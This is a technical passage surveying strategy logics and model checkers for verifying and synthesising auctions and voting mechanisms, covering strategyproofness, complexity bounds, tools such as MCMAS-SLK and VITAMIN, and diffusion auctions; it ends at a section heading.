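It means that no advertiser can do better in the next round by switching to a strategy of size at most *k*. The limit hardly matters here, because only one bid affects the next round, and any bid can be made with a strategy like "always bid 5", which has size 1, or 2 with recall.

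The limit matters when utility accumulates over several rounds. Suppose Ann values a painting at 10 in each of two first-price auctions, ties go to her, and Bob bids 7 in the first round and 4 in the second. (This example is not from the paper.)

| Ann's strategy | Size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always bid 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| always bid 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| if she knows it is round 2, bid 4; otherwise bid 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

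"Always bid 7" is a best response if *k* is 1, because no constant bid earns more than 6, but it is not a best response if *k* is 3. "No profitable deviation" therefore means only that Ann cannot gain by switching to a plan within the designer's complexity limit. This may be the right standard for people or simple bidding programs, but a competitor with better software could still profit from deviating.

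Strategyproofness is much more demanding than NE(s, k), which keeps the others' strategies fixed. Using the limit in the dominance formula would remove that difference but would still ignore complicated deviations over several rounds. In a one-round direct-revelation mechanism, the limit would exclude no lies, because for a given type every lie is a constant report. One profitable simple lie shows that a direct-revelation mechanism is not strategyproof, but if no simple lie is profitable in a repeated auction, a longer strategy still might be.

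Raising *k* may not close the gap completely, because conditions can refer only to the basic facts and what agents know about them. A natural strategy therefore has to treat two positions with the same facts alike, even if the agent can tell them apart. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that neither their logic nor SL[F] can express everything the other can.

The restriction makes checking much easier because a checker has to store only short lists of rules, not a choice for every possible history. With *k* as part of the input, model checking is PSPACE-complete with or without recall, whereas it is generally undecidable when hidden information is combined with unlimited recall. Mittelmann's *Logics for Reasoning about Auctions* lists a model checker for this logic as future work, so the auction results were proved by hand.

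Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, implement a related logic in which each action uses up part of a budget. They prove that model checking takes polynomial time if the budget and the limit on strategy size are both fixed. Their program runs in the model-checking tool VITAMIN, and they test it on a drone rescue. In this logic, the amount an action uses up depends only on the agent and the action. What an advertiser pays for a bid in a keyword auction depends on the other bids, so the logic would need to change before it could track an advertiser's spending.

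## How the check runs and what it costs

Maubert and colleagues turn the rules that define the value of an SLK[F] formula into a recursive procedure for computing it. The procedure needs fairly little memory but can take an enormous amount of time.

### Evaluating a formula

The procedure takes a formula, a position and an assignment of strategies, and returns a number. It calls itself on the parts of the formula and combines the results.

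| Formula | What the procedure does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| p | looks up the value at the position | nothing |
| ∃s<sub>a</sub> φ | evaluates φ under each uniform strategy of *a* in turn | the current strategy and the highest value so far |
| (a, s<sub>a</sub>)φ | switches *a* to s<sub>a</sub> and evaluates φ | the changed assignment |
| K<sub>a</sub>φ | evaluates φ at each position that looks the same to *a* | the lowest value so far |
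| f(φ₁, …, φₘ) | evaluates the parts and applies *f* | the values of the parts |
| next φ | moves one step along the play and evaluates φ | the next position |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | walks along the play, evaluating both parts at each position | the lowest φ₁ so far, the best result so far and the positions visited |

Plays are infinite, but the walk for "until" can stop at the first position it has already visited. The model has finitely many positions, so every play eventually returns to one. Memoryless agents then act as they did before, so the play repeats the same loop forever. Repeating the loop gives the same values of φ₁ and φ₂, and the lowest φ₁ so far cannot rise, so no later position can improve on the best result. In a mechanism, the loop is the final position. A play of the small Dutch auction visits at most five different positions: the four prices and a final position.

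The procedure stores a strategy as a list with one action for each position. The Dutch auction has 52 reachable positions and two actions, so a strategy takes 52 bits. An assignment contains one list for each agent and each free variable. Each recursive call works on a shorter formula than its caller did, so the number of calls open at once never exceeds the length of the formula, and finished calls release their memory. The total space is therefore at most the length of the formula times a polynomial in the size of the input.

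Memory aside, the check could take a very long time. Ann cannot see Bob's type, so she can distinguish only 26 cases among the 52 positions, which gives her 2²⁶ uniform strategies, or about 67 million. Bob has as many. The dominance formula quantifies over both bidders' strategies, so the procedure would go through about 4.5 quadrillion pairs. Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because from a given initial position only the price at which each bidder first bids, if any, matters. That leaves five plans per bidder and 25 pairs. A practical program has to use shortcuts like this, although a proof about memory use does not need them.

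### Why polynomial space is enough, and why less may not be

Maubert and colleagues define the model-checking problem as deciding whether a sentence's value at a given position in a model lies in a given set of acceptable values, such as {1}. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete if every function in F is computable in polynomial space.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The assumption about F matters because a formula may contain any function the designer likes, and a very hard one would take more resources to compute than the rest of the check. Subtraction, comparison and finding the second-highest of several numbers are all easy to compute. With such functions,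 SLK[F] is in the same complexity class as true-or-false Strategy Logic with memoryless strategies, even though its formulas take numerical values.

In proving that the voting logic is also PSPACE-complete, Troquard translates a standard PSPACE-complete problem into it. The problem is to decide statements such as "there is a value for *a*₁ such that, for every value of *a*₂, there is a value for *a*₃ that makes this formula true". Troquard assigns one voter to each variable and counts the variable as true if that voter ranks *x* above *y*. The statement then becomes a formula starting with ◇<sub>1</sub>□<sub>2</sub>◇<sub>3</sub>, whose operators change the ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The difficulty comes from the alternation of "there is" and "for every", and doesn't depend on the voting rule.

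### Strategyproofness needs only one kind of quantifier

With honest strategies assigned to *s*, the formula DSE(s) has no alternation, since its only strategy quantifiers are the universal ones in ∀t. A counterexample consists of an agent, an initial position and a single list of strategies *t* under which that agent gains by deviating. A program can check a counterexample in polynomial time by following the plays with and without the deviation to their ends and comparing the agent's utilities, provided the functions in F are quick to compute.

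Every failure of strategyproofness therefore has a short witness that is easy to check. Problems with this property form the class coNP, which most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, to be smaller than PSPACE. (This bound follows from the shape of the formula and is not a published result.)

A direct-revelation mechanism is even easier to check, because only the reports at the initial position matter and an explicit model already contains a transition for every combination of reports. The number of comparisons is therefore polynomial in the size of the model.

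Other properties take more computation to check. The implementation formula is true when there is a list of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating, so it has an existential block of quantifiers followed by a universal one. If the designer also asks whether some set of rules makes every equilibrium fair, the formula has three alternating blocks. Questions of this kind arise when generating a mechanism from a formula.

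### Other logics and other kinds of memory

The complexity of model checking varies greatly with the logic and with what agents can see and remember. The table combines results from Jamroga and Penczek for ATL, Mogavero and colleagues for Strategy Logic, Bouyer and colleagues for SL[F], and Maubert and colleagues for SLK[F]. All the results are for explicit models, in which the input lists every transition.

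| Logic | Information and memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | full information | polynomial time |
| ATL | hidden information, memoryless | polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems |
| ATL | hidden information, perfect recall | undecidable |
| SLK[F] | hidden information, memoryless | PSPACE-complete |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | full information, perfect recall | doubly exponential time |
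| Strategy Logic, SL[F] | full information, perfect recall | decidable but non-elementary |

"Non-elementary" means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time for all formulas. The *one-goal* fragment of Strategy Logic avoids this by allowing only one set of bindings after the quantifiers, so the formula describes a single play for each choice of strategies. Expressing dominance requires comparing two plays, so it falls outside the fragment.

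Checking an ATL formula with full information takes little computation because the checker never has to list whole strategies. To find where a coalition can eventually bring about *p*, it starts with the positions where *p* is true. It then adds every position from which the coalition can force the next step into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. It looks at each transition at most once for each part of the formula. This method fails with hidden information, because uniformity links an agent's choices at positions it can't tell apart.

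Even a polynomial-time check can take long if the model is huge. With *k* agents who each have *d* actions, there can be *d*<sup>k</sup> transitions from every position. In practice, modellers instead write a compact description, such as one small state machine per agent. Jamroga and Penczek report that checking ATL with full information is EXPTIME-complete in the length of such a description, which means that it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. With hidden information and memoryless strategies, it is only PSPACE-complete. Hidden information makes explicit models harder to check but seems to make compact ones easier, because agents who see less have far fewer uniform strategies. In the Dutch auction, Ann has 2²⁶ uniform strategies, but she would have 2⁵² if she could see Bob's type.

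Despite the undecidability result for perfect recall, repeated auctions can still be checked if they are mechanisms in the sense of Maubert and colleagues. Every play of such a mechanism reaches a final position, so only finitely many histories are possible before the end. The modeller can turn each history into a separate position and link those that look the same to an agent. Memoryless strategies in the larger model then correspond to perfect-recall strategies in the original. This construction is not in their paper, which leaves the undecidable combination for later work and notes that some decidable cases are known. The larger model can be very large. If two bidders choose among ten bids in each of five successive auctions, there are ten billion complete histories.

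### Would a simple loop do?

A direct-revelation mechanism is just a table from reports to outcomes, so one could write a short program that goes through the table and skip the logic altogether. For each of *n* agents, the program tries every true type, every false report and every list of reports by the others. If each agent has |Θ| types, this takes

n × |Θ| × (|Θ| − 1) × |Θ|<sup>n−1</sup>

comparisons, slightly fewer than n|Θ|<sup>n+1</sup>.

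| Mechanism | Type profiles | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 3 types each | 9 | 36 |
| 5 bidders, 10 types each | 100,000 | 4.5 million |
| 5 voters, 4 candidates | 8 million | 916 million |
| 10 bidders, 10 types each | 10 billion | 900 billion |
| 5 voters, 5 candidates | 25 billion | 14.8 trillion |

At a billion comparisons per second, checking the auction with five bidders takes a few milliseconds, and checking the election with five candidates takes about four hours. The election check is faster if the voting rule treats all voters alike, because then only the number of copies of each ballot matters and checking one voter's lies is enough. The five-candidate election then needs about 130 billion comparisons, which take roughly two minutes.

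The model of Maubert and colleagues is much larger than the check requires. With five bidders and ten types each, it has 100,000 initial positions, one per type profile. Each position allows 100,000 joint reports, so the model has ten billion transitions, although the check needs only 4.5 million comparisons. The recursive procedure increases the work further because ∀t ranges over lists of strategies. A bidder's strategy prescribes a report for each of ten possible types, so there are 10¹⁰ strategies per bidder and 10⁵⁰ lists, even ignoring what bidders do after the auction.

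A designer who only wants to know whether a small one-step mechanism is strategyproof should therefore write the loop. The case for a logic is stronger when the rules have several stages. The table would then need an entry for every combination of the agents' strategies, and in an auction with just 40 open positions and two actions at each, a bidder who sees everything has about a trillion strategies. The game graph is still small, but a checker benefits from that only if it works on the graph without listing the strategies. This is often easy for a Nash equilibrium. If the other agents' strategies are fixed, the checker only has to find which final positions an agent can reach by varying their own actions, as long as no play takes the agent through two positions that look the same to them.

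Compact descriptions of voting rules also help, because with the lists of points in Troquard's prototype, a program can find the winner in time proportional to the number of voters times the number of candidates. *Generalised scoring rules*, which Troquard describes but did not implement, also cover more complicated procedures such as the single transferable vote. A hand-written loop could also use these descriptions, but it would still go through the profiles one by one.

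*Symbolic* model checkers handle many cases at once by storing sets of positions as binary decision diagrams. These are graphs that test one true-or-false variable at a time and share identical parts. A diagram can represent a very large set in a small space, but its size depends on the order of the variables. Jamroga and Penczek give a formula on *n* pairs of variables whose diagram needs 2*n* nodes in a good order and 2<sup>n+1</sup> in a bad one. For 20 pairs, the good order needs 40 nodes and the bad one about two million.

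A general checker also accepts many properties in one language. Someone who has modelled an auction can check strategyproofness, individual rationality, budget balance or what bidders know by changing the formula. This saves programming time more than computing time, and it lets people test one checker thoroughly and rely on it for all these properties.

### MCMAS and its Strategy Logic versions

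MCMAS is one of the oldest and most widely used model checkers for multi-agent systems. It accepts ATL and formulas about knowledge. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extends it to Strategy Logic with knowledge operators. In this extension, strategies are memoryless and formulas are either true or false. When a formula fails, the program returns strategies for the universally quantified variables as a counterexample. For a strategyproofness formula, these strategies would describe a manipulation.

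MCMAS-SLK stores pairs of a position and an assignment of strategies, so its performance depends on the number of possible strategies as well as the number of positions. Its performance differed considerably between two experiments on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

The dining cryptographers protocol lets a group of diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without revealing who. Čermák and colleagues checked that a diner who has not paid learns nothing more than this, whatever strategies everyone follows. The check took 2 seconds with 10 diners (45,056 reachable positions) and 768 seconds with 17 diners (9.4 million positions). Checking the corresponding formula without strategies took 0.13 seconds for 17 diners, not counting the time to compute the reachable positions.

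In the other experiment, agents propose how to divide a cake, and the environment cuts it and hands out the pieces. The formula means that the environment has a strategy under which at least one Nash equilibrium exists and every Nash equilibrium gives all the agents a fair piece. This is a mechanism-design problem, and its formula has three alternating blocks of quantifiers. The program solved it for two agents and a cake of size 2, and produced the environment's strategy. It failed for a cake of size 3, although that model has only 29 reachable positions. The encoding needed 105 Boolean variables, mostly for strategies, and the diagrams grew to around a billion nodes.

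Another version, MCMAS-SL[1G], accepts the one-goal fragment. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a newer checker for ATL\* that outperforms MCMAS-SL[1G] and is considerably faster still when plays are finite. Finite plays would suit mechanisms well, but neither ATL\* nor the one-goal fragment can express the comparison of two plays that dominance requires. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) works with full Strategy Logic and uses MCMAS for its experiments. It shrinks the model and returns a third answer, "undefined", when the smaller model is too coarse to determine the truth value.

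### What other tools have checked about voting

STV looks for memoryless strategies that guarantee a goal under hidden information. Its developers have used it to check, for example, whether voters can achieve their goals in a voting procedure or whether an intruder can break the secrecy of the ballot. According to *STV+Reductions* (2023), the rapid growth in the number of positions still prevents verifying "anything but toy models". *STV+AGR* (2022) tries to limit this growth by checking groups of agents separately, under assumptions about how the rest behave.

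*Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* (2022) models the Polish postal vote of 2020. After simplifying the model, the researchers could check it with three voters, three candidates, one municipal office and one electoral commission. This was only one more voter than they could check without the simplification, but some attacks on voting systems appear only with three or more voters.

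Model checkers can handle many more voters if the question is easier. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) uses a model checker called IMITATOR to find a strategy by which one voter can vote for the first candidate before a deadline. IMITATOR succeeded within 120 seconds with as many as 180 voters and two candidates. When the researchers asked about two or three voters together, computation time soon rose steeply. The formula covers only whether a voter can cast a certain vote in time, not whether an honest vote is best.

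### VITAMIN and the missing tool for SL[F]

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, criticise MCMAS for being hard to extend and STV for supporting only certain logics and models. Their tool, also called VITAMIN, keeps logics, models and checking algorithms in separate modules, so developers can add one without changing the others. Users without a background in logic can build a small model in a web browser by answering questions about the agents, positions and actions. The 2024 paper reports no running times, and its worked example has two agents and four positions. VITAMIN supported 12 logics by October 2025, according to *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025). One of them is the version of ATL in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) that limits how complex strategies can be.

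VITAMIN also comes closest to supporting numerical formulas about strategies. *Theory and Practice of Quantitative ATL* (Ferrando, Luongo and colleagues, 2025) implements ATL[F], which adds the functions of F to ATL. The logic that Aruta and colleagues tested on a drone rescue belongs to the same family. But both logics keep ATL's coalition operator, so they share its difficulty with strategyproofness.

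No published tool appears to handle SL[F] or SLK[F]. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) lists MCMAS, MCK, STV and VITAMIN as successful model checkers for strategic logics but mentions none for SL[F]. The published results on auctions in these two logics are pen-and-paper proofs, so there are no measured running times to compare with the PSPACE theorem.

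MCMAS-SLK would probably be enough for a designer working on small auctions. A finite model has finitely many possible utilities, so true-or-false formulas can replace the numerical comparison. For each amount *u*, the formula requires that if a lie gives the agent at least *u*, honesty also gives at least *u* against the same strategies from the other agents. Čermák and colleagues write the equilibrium condition for their cake problem this way, using slice sizes instead of utilities.

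Their method of encoding strategies allows a rough estimate of how the check would scale. In the auction with two bidders and three types, a strategy needs two bits for the report at each type, or six bits in total. The sentence that records the reports and quantifies over the honest strategies has four strategy variables, two for *s* and two for *t*, so the strategies need 24 Boolean variables, well below the 105 of the failed cake problem. An auction with five bidders and ten types, which the simple loop checks in milliseconds, would need ten strategy variables of 40 bits each, or 400 Boolean variables.

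## Generating a mechanism from a formula and rechecking it when the rules change

A model checker needs a finished mechanism, but a designer who has only a list of requirements can have a program search for a game graph that satisfies a formula expressing them. In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann and colleagues treat this task, called *synthesis*, as a satisfiability problem for SL[F]. Given a sentence and a threshold above −1, the problem is to decide whether some finite weighted concurrent game structure gives the sentence at least that value.

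### Why the search needs limits

This question is undecidable whenever F contains the constant "true", "or" and "not", which practically every specification uses.

Laroussinie and Markey (2013), in *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts*, show why synthesis is difficult for the version of ATL in which chosen strategies stay in force. A strategy assigns an action to every history of play, so it can be represented by labelling each node in the tree of all histories with the chosen action. "There is a strategy" then becomes "there is a way to label the tree", and algorithms exist for questions about labelled trees. But the translated formula must also specify where each joint action leads. A program that checks a mechanism copies this from the game graph. In synthesis the graph is unknown, and if the number of actions has no limit, no finite set of labels can describe it.

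Either of two restrictions removes the problem. If the designer fixes the list of actions in advance, there are finitely many joint actions, and the labels can describe where each one leads. If the agents take turns, one agent alone determines each next position, so a label can mark the position that agent chooses. Mittelmann and colleagues extend both results to SL[F], provided that prices, payments and other basic quantities come from a finite list of values. None of these conditions is a serious limitation for auctions, where bids usually come in fixed steps.

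Even without a limit on actions, a program could generate and check finite game graphs one by one, smallest first. With a finite list of values, it would eventually find a mechanism if one existed. If none existed, it would run forever, and because the problem is undecidable, no general test can determine when to stop the search. The problem is harder when infinite games are allowed. Pshenitsyn (2026) proves in *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* that deciding whether a sentence of Strategy Logic holds in some finite or countably infinite game is as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. No program can list all the satisfiable sentences, even if it runs forever, and this remains true even if "next" is the only temporal operator.

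Synthesis also requires strategies with perfect recall, whereas the checking procedure for SLK[F] uses memoryless ones. Laroussinie and Markey show that memoryless strategies make satisfiability undecidable again, even if the agents take turns. The difference is manageable for mechanisms because a memoryless check is possible if each history has its own position, as described earlier for repeated auctions.

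### From the highest value down

For a finite list V of basic values, a sentence φ can take only finitely many values across all possible games, at most |V| to the power of the length of φ. The algorithm of Mittelmann and colleagues uses this fact:

1. Compute a finite list that contains every value φ could take, and sort it from highest to lowest.
2. For the highest value, build a tree automaton, a device that accepts exactly those labelled trees on which φ reaches the value. Test whether it accepts any tree.
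3. If it does, extract a tree that folds back into a finite graph, and return the graph as the mechanism.
4. If it does not, move to the next value and repeat.

The first mechanism the search finds is therefore optimal for the specification. If the requirements are all yes-or-no rules that are compatible with each other, the search succeeds at the value 1. If they conflict, as efficiency and strict budget balance do in many settings, the designer can include a graded quantity such as the total valuation and get the best achievable compromise.

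The running time depends on how strategy quantifiers alternate. Successive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, and with *k* nested blocks the problem takes (*k* + 1)-fold exponential time. Mittelmann and colleagues report no implementation.

### A specification based on the Japanese auction

In a Japanese auction, the price rises step by step and bidders drop out until one is left and buys at the current price. Mittelmann and colleagues give each bidder two actions, *accept* and *decline*, and write nine rules. The first eight apply at every position of every play.

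| Rules | Requirement |
|---|---|
| J1 | the price starts at 0, the initial position never recurs, and every play ends |
| J2 | the good counts as sold exactly when there is a winner |
| J3, J4 | the price rises by a fixed step until the good is sold or another step would exceed 1; then play ends |
| J5, J6 | a bidder wins exactly when no one else is still active |
| J7, J8 | the winner pays the current price and the others pay nothing |
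| J9 | for every type profile, some Nash equilibrium is individually rational and efficient |

They prove that some mechanism gives the conjunction of all nine rules the value 1, so the algorithm will return such a mechanism. To avoid needing rules for ties, they assume that no two bidders have the same type.

The returned mechanism need not be a Japanese auction, because none of the rules mentions *accept* or *decline*. The program could return a game in which accepting means leaving, or one in which bidders who have left can come back. Pauly's specification for choosing between two outcomes has the same weakness, since a procedure with swapped ballots also satisfies it. A designer who cares what the actions mean has to record them in the positions and add rules about them.

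Suppose the program returns the natural version, in which accepting means staying in and declining means leaving for good. Let the possible prices be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and let Ann's type be 1 and Bob's 2/3. In one Nash equilibrium, Ann always accepts and Bob leaves at once. Ann then pays 1/3, and the result is efficient and individually rational, as J9 requires. In another, Bob always accepts and Ann leaves at once. Bob then gets the painting for 1/3 although Ann values it more, and Ann cannot win by staying because Bob never leaves. To exclude this equilibrium, the designer would have to apply the requirement to every equilibrium, as in strong implementation.

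The whole specification takes triply exponential time (3-EXPTIME) because J9, like the implementation formula, has a block of existential quantifiers followed by a block of universal ones. Rules J1 to J8 alone would take doubly exponential time. Mittelmann and colleagues point out that these bounds are in the size of the formula, which is typically small. But J9 has a clause for every type profile, and with ten bidders and ten possible types, there are more than 3.6 million profiles even if all the bidders' types must differ.

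The second example, for agents who take turns, is an English auction with two bidders. Its specification includes the total valuation in the best Nash equilibrium as a number to maximise. One of the rules, E6, lacks an arrow, and no mechanism can satisfy it as printed. When several type profiles are combined with "and", the algorithm maximises the lowest total over the profiles, which can hide inefficiency. With types 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the lowest total cannot exceed 2/3, because one bidder may have type 1/3 and the other 2/3. A mechanism that sold to Bob when his type is 2/3 and Ann's is 1 would reach the same minimum. Subtracting each profile's highest possible total from its actual total solves the problem, because the algorithm then minimises the largest loss of efficiency.

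### Adding truthfulness to the specification

A mechanism can satisfy J9 even if honesty is not a good strategy, and even if a bidder has no strategy that is always best. For example, the small Dutch auction described earlier satisfies J9 when the bidders' types differ, although Ann has no dominant strategy if her type is 1. The replacement for J9 below is derived from the published definitions and does not appear in the paper.

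Give each agent *a* a separate strategy variable s<sub>a,τ</sub> for each possible type τ. For a type profile θ, let s(θ) be the list in which every agent uses the strategy for their type in θ. Let final<sub>a</sub>(τ) be agent *a*'s final utility if their type is τ. The dominance formula for that type is

DS(s<sub>a,τ</sub>, a, τ) = ∀t [ (a, t<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub>(τ) ≤ (a, s<sub>a,τ</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub>(τ) ]

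and the new rule is

∃s [ for every agent *a* and type τ, DS(s<sub>a,τ</sub>, a, τ); and for every profile θ, (everyone, s(θ)) eventually (*ter* and IR(θ) and EF(θ)) ]

where IR(θ) and EF(θ) are the conditions for individual rationality and efficiency.

The new rule requires a single list of strategies for all profiles, because ∃s comes before "for every profile". J9 does not require this. Bob has one strategy for each of his own types, and his strategy cannot depend on Ann's type because the positions of a synthesised game contain no types. The second half of the rule excludes auctions that never sell anything.

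By the revelation principle, a direct-revelation mechanism that runs the synthesised game with the strategies s<sub>a,τ</sub> for the reported types is then strategyproof.

The natural Japanese auction satisfies the new rule. A dominant strategy for each bidder is to stay in as long as the next price is below their type. A bidder who leaves when the next price equals their type loses nothing, because buying at that price would give them zero utility. The table shows the resulting direct-revelation mechanism.

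| | Bob reports 1/3 | Bob reports 2/3 | Bob reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann reports 1/3 | no sale | Bob pays 1/3 | Bob pays 1/3 |
| Ann reports 2/3 | Ann pays 1/3 | no sale | Bob pays 2/3 |
| Ann reports 1 | Ann pays 1/3 | Ann pays 2/3 | no sale |

This is a second-price auction that cancels the sale after a tie. Cancelling is inefficient, but it is allowed because types are assumed to differ. A bidder can still cause a tie by lying, so the dominance clauses have to cover ties too, and they do.

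Dominance survives play over several rounds here, unlike in the second-price auction where Bob heard Ann's report. While Ann is still in the auction, the others can see only that she hasn't left, and after she leaves, nothing they do affects her utility. The same strategy is therefore dominant with any number of bidders.

Like J9, the new rule has an existential block followed by a universal one, so its complexity is still triply exponential. It has one dominance clause per agent and type, which makes 100 for ten bidders with ten types each, but there is still one outcome clause per profile.

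### Updating a game graph

Organisations often adjust an existing procedure instead of designing a new one. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, give the example of a university that wants to correct an unfair selection procedure without replacing it. Their Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB) extends ATL with names for positions and with three *updates*:

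- change whether a basic fact is true at a named position;
- redirect the arrow for one joint action from one named position to another;
- add a new named position, where every fact is false and every joint action leads back to the same place.

The formula @<sub>α</sub>φ means that φ is true at the position named α, and [π]φ means that φ is true after the update π. The formula [π₁; π₂]φ chains two updates and means that φ is true after both changes to the game.

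For mechanisms, Galimullin and colleagues use facts for which alternative the mechanism has chosen, which ones each agent dislikes, and how each agent ranks any two. They write the Pareto optimality of an alternative *i* as

pareto<sub>i</sub> = for every agent *a* and alternative *j* other than *i*, pref<sub>a</sub>(j, i) → for some agent *b*, pref<sub>b</sub>(i, j)

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always (for every *i*, chosen<sub>i</sub> → pareto<sub>i</sub>) means that the coalition C can ensure that the mechanism chooses only Pareto-optimal alternatives. If C is empty, it means that the mechanism does so however the agents behave. Putting [π₁; …; πₙ] in front of the formula makes it a statement about the modified mechanism.

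Their formula for individual rationality is

for every agent *a* and alternative *i*, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ always not (chosen<sub>i</sub> and disliked<sub>a</sub>(i))

The formula is weaker than its stated reading, "each agent can avoid all disliked alternatives", because the agent may use a different strategy for each alternative. Suppose Ann dislikes *x* and *y* and has only two actions, one leading to *x* and the other to *y*. She can avoid either one, so the formula is true, but she always ends up with something she dislikes. Moving "for every alternative *i*" inside ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ corrects this.

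The paper has no formula for strategyproofness, but LAMB can express it for a small rule. Take the motion with two voters, and give each pair of votes its own final position, named *yy*, *yn*, *ny* and *nn*, with voter 1's vote first. A voter can gain from lying only if changing that voter's ballot from no to yes turns a pass into a failure. A supporter would then vote no, and an opponent would vote yes. The rule is therefore strategyproof if and only if this formula is true:

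SP = (@<sub>ny</sub>*passed* → @<sub>yy</sub>*passed*) and (@<sub>nn</sub>*passed* → @<sub>yn</sub>*passed*) and (@<sub>yn</sub>*passed* → @<sub>yy</sub>*passed*) and (@<sub>nn</sub>*passed* → @<sub>ny</sub>*passed*)

| Change to the rule | The motion passes after | SP after the change |
|---|---|---|
| none | *yy* | true |
| make *passed* true at *ny* | *yy*, *ny* | true; voter 2 now decides alone |
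| make *passed* true at *nn* | *yy*, *nn* | false |

After the last change, an opponent who expects the other voter to say no should vote yes. For larger elections, the formula has the same defect as the ATL version, since the designer has to write out the comparisons.

Checking a LAMB formula takes polynomial time, like checking ATL with full information. Deciding whether some update of limited size would make a property true is NP-complete. For the broken rule in the last row, if only one result can be changed, the only repair is to make the motion fail at *nn* again. If two changes are allowed, another repair is to let the motion pass whatever the votes, which makes the rule strategyproof but useless. The designer therefore needs to include a formula for every property the repaired rule should keep.

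Other updates change what agents can do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant or revoke an action for chosen agents at every position that meets a condition. Model checking again takes polynomial time, and deciding whether a bounded update achieves a goal is again NP-complete. Adding knowledge operators makes model checking as hard as it is for memoryless ATL with hidden information.

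Revoking and granting actions affect strategyproofness differently, though the paper does not discuss this. Revoking actions cannot make a dominant strategy stop being dominant, provided the agent can still follow it, because there are fewer strategies to compare it with and the remaining plays lead to the same outcomes. A designer can therefore ban some dishonest reports without rechecking the mechanism. A cap on bids does require a recheck, because a bidder whose value exceeds the cap can no longer report it. Granting an action always requires a new check, as in the median rule example, where the newly allowed ballot did not fit the line.

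### Auctions that spread through a network

In a diffusion auction, the seller at first reaches only their own contacts and relies on these buyers to change the game by inviting others. A buyer's type consists of a value and a set of friends, and an honest buyer bids their value and invites all their friends.

The second-price auction ensures only half of this. Suppose Ann values the painting at 10, Bob at 7, and Ann's friend Carol at 12. If Ann doesn't invite Carol, she wins and has utility 3. If she does, she loses and has utility 0. The seller would have to pay Ann at least 3 for the invitation, which is all the extra revenue it brings, since Carol pays 10 instead of Ann paying 7. But if the reward is Ann's reported value minus 7, she can report 11 and collect 4. The designer therefore has to check bids and invitations together.

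In *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, Galimullin and colleagues develop two logics for diffusion auctions in which several sellers each offer a copy of the same item. Lⁿ, the logic for *n* sellers, describes a network at one moment and after invitations. SLⁿ adds an operator for expressing what groups of sellers can achieve.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2ut<sub>α</sub> − ut<sub>β</sub> ≥ 3 | a linear inequality between agents' utilities |
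| ♡α | agent α gets an item |
| □φ | φ is true of all the current agent's friends |
| [σ₁: β₁, …, σₙ: βₙ]φ | if each seller σ<sub>i</sub> is able to pay buyer β<sub>i</sub> to invite all their friends, φ is true afterwards |
| ⟨σ₁: β₁, …, σₙ: βₙ⟩φ | the sellers are able to make these payments, and φ is true afterwards |
| ⟨C⟩φ, in SLⁿ only | the sellers in C can choose whom to pay so that φ is true whatever the other sellers do |

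Sellers may also pay nobody. A seller can pay a buyer only if the buyer is already in that seller's auction and the seller can afford the payment. If two sellers approach the same buyer, the higher offer wins.

With a single seller, "ut<sub>α</sub> = 3 and [α](ut<sub>α</sub> > 3)" means that α's utility is 3 and would rise if the seller paid α to invite friends. In one example, a seller has 5 in cash and a best offer of 2, for a total of 7. The seller spends all 5 on an invitation, which brings in a buyer who pays 9.

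A list of payments is a one-step Nash equilibrium if no seller would do better by paying a different buyer. If the listed payments give each seller σ<sub>i</sub> the utility m<sub>i</sub>, the condition is

for every seller σ<sub>i</sub> and every buyer γ, [σ₁: β₁, …, σ<sub>i</sub>: γ, …, σₙ: βₙ] ut<sub>σᵢ</sub> ≤ m<sub>i</sub>

where γ can also stand for paying nobody. The printed formula has angle brackets in place of the square ones. It is then false whenever some buyer is out of a seller's reach, because the deviation is impossible, and some buyers always are in a network worth exploring. With square brackets, impossible deviations do no harm. In an example with two sellers, a pair of payments raises their utilities from 2 each to 3 and 4. It is not an equilibrium, because the first seller could get 4 by paying another buyer, who would bring in the most valuable customer.

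The complexity results assume finite networks and allocation, payment and utility functions that are easy enough to compute.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is a formula of Lⁿ true? | polynomial time |
| Can the sellers together reach a goal through some sequence of payments? | NP-complete |
| Is a formula of SLⁿ true? | PSPACE-complete |

These logics cannot yet test whether buyers are truthful, because only sellers make choices. The model fixes what each buyer is willing to pay, and a buyer who accepts a payment always invites everyone. One can use "ut<sub>Ann</sub> = *m* → [Ann](ut<sub>Ann</sub> ≥ *m*)" to check that an invitation does not hurt Ann, but one cannot check whether she could gain by combining a false bid with a partial list of friends. Even the simpler check needs a suitable utility function. In the worked examples, a buyer's utility is the money they have left, not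 counting the value of the item, so winning counts as a loss. Galimullin and colleagues leave buyers' strategies and incomplete information to future work.

### The agenda for dynamic strategy logics

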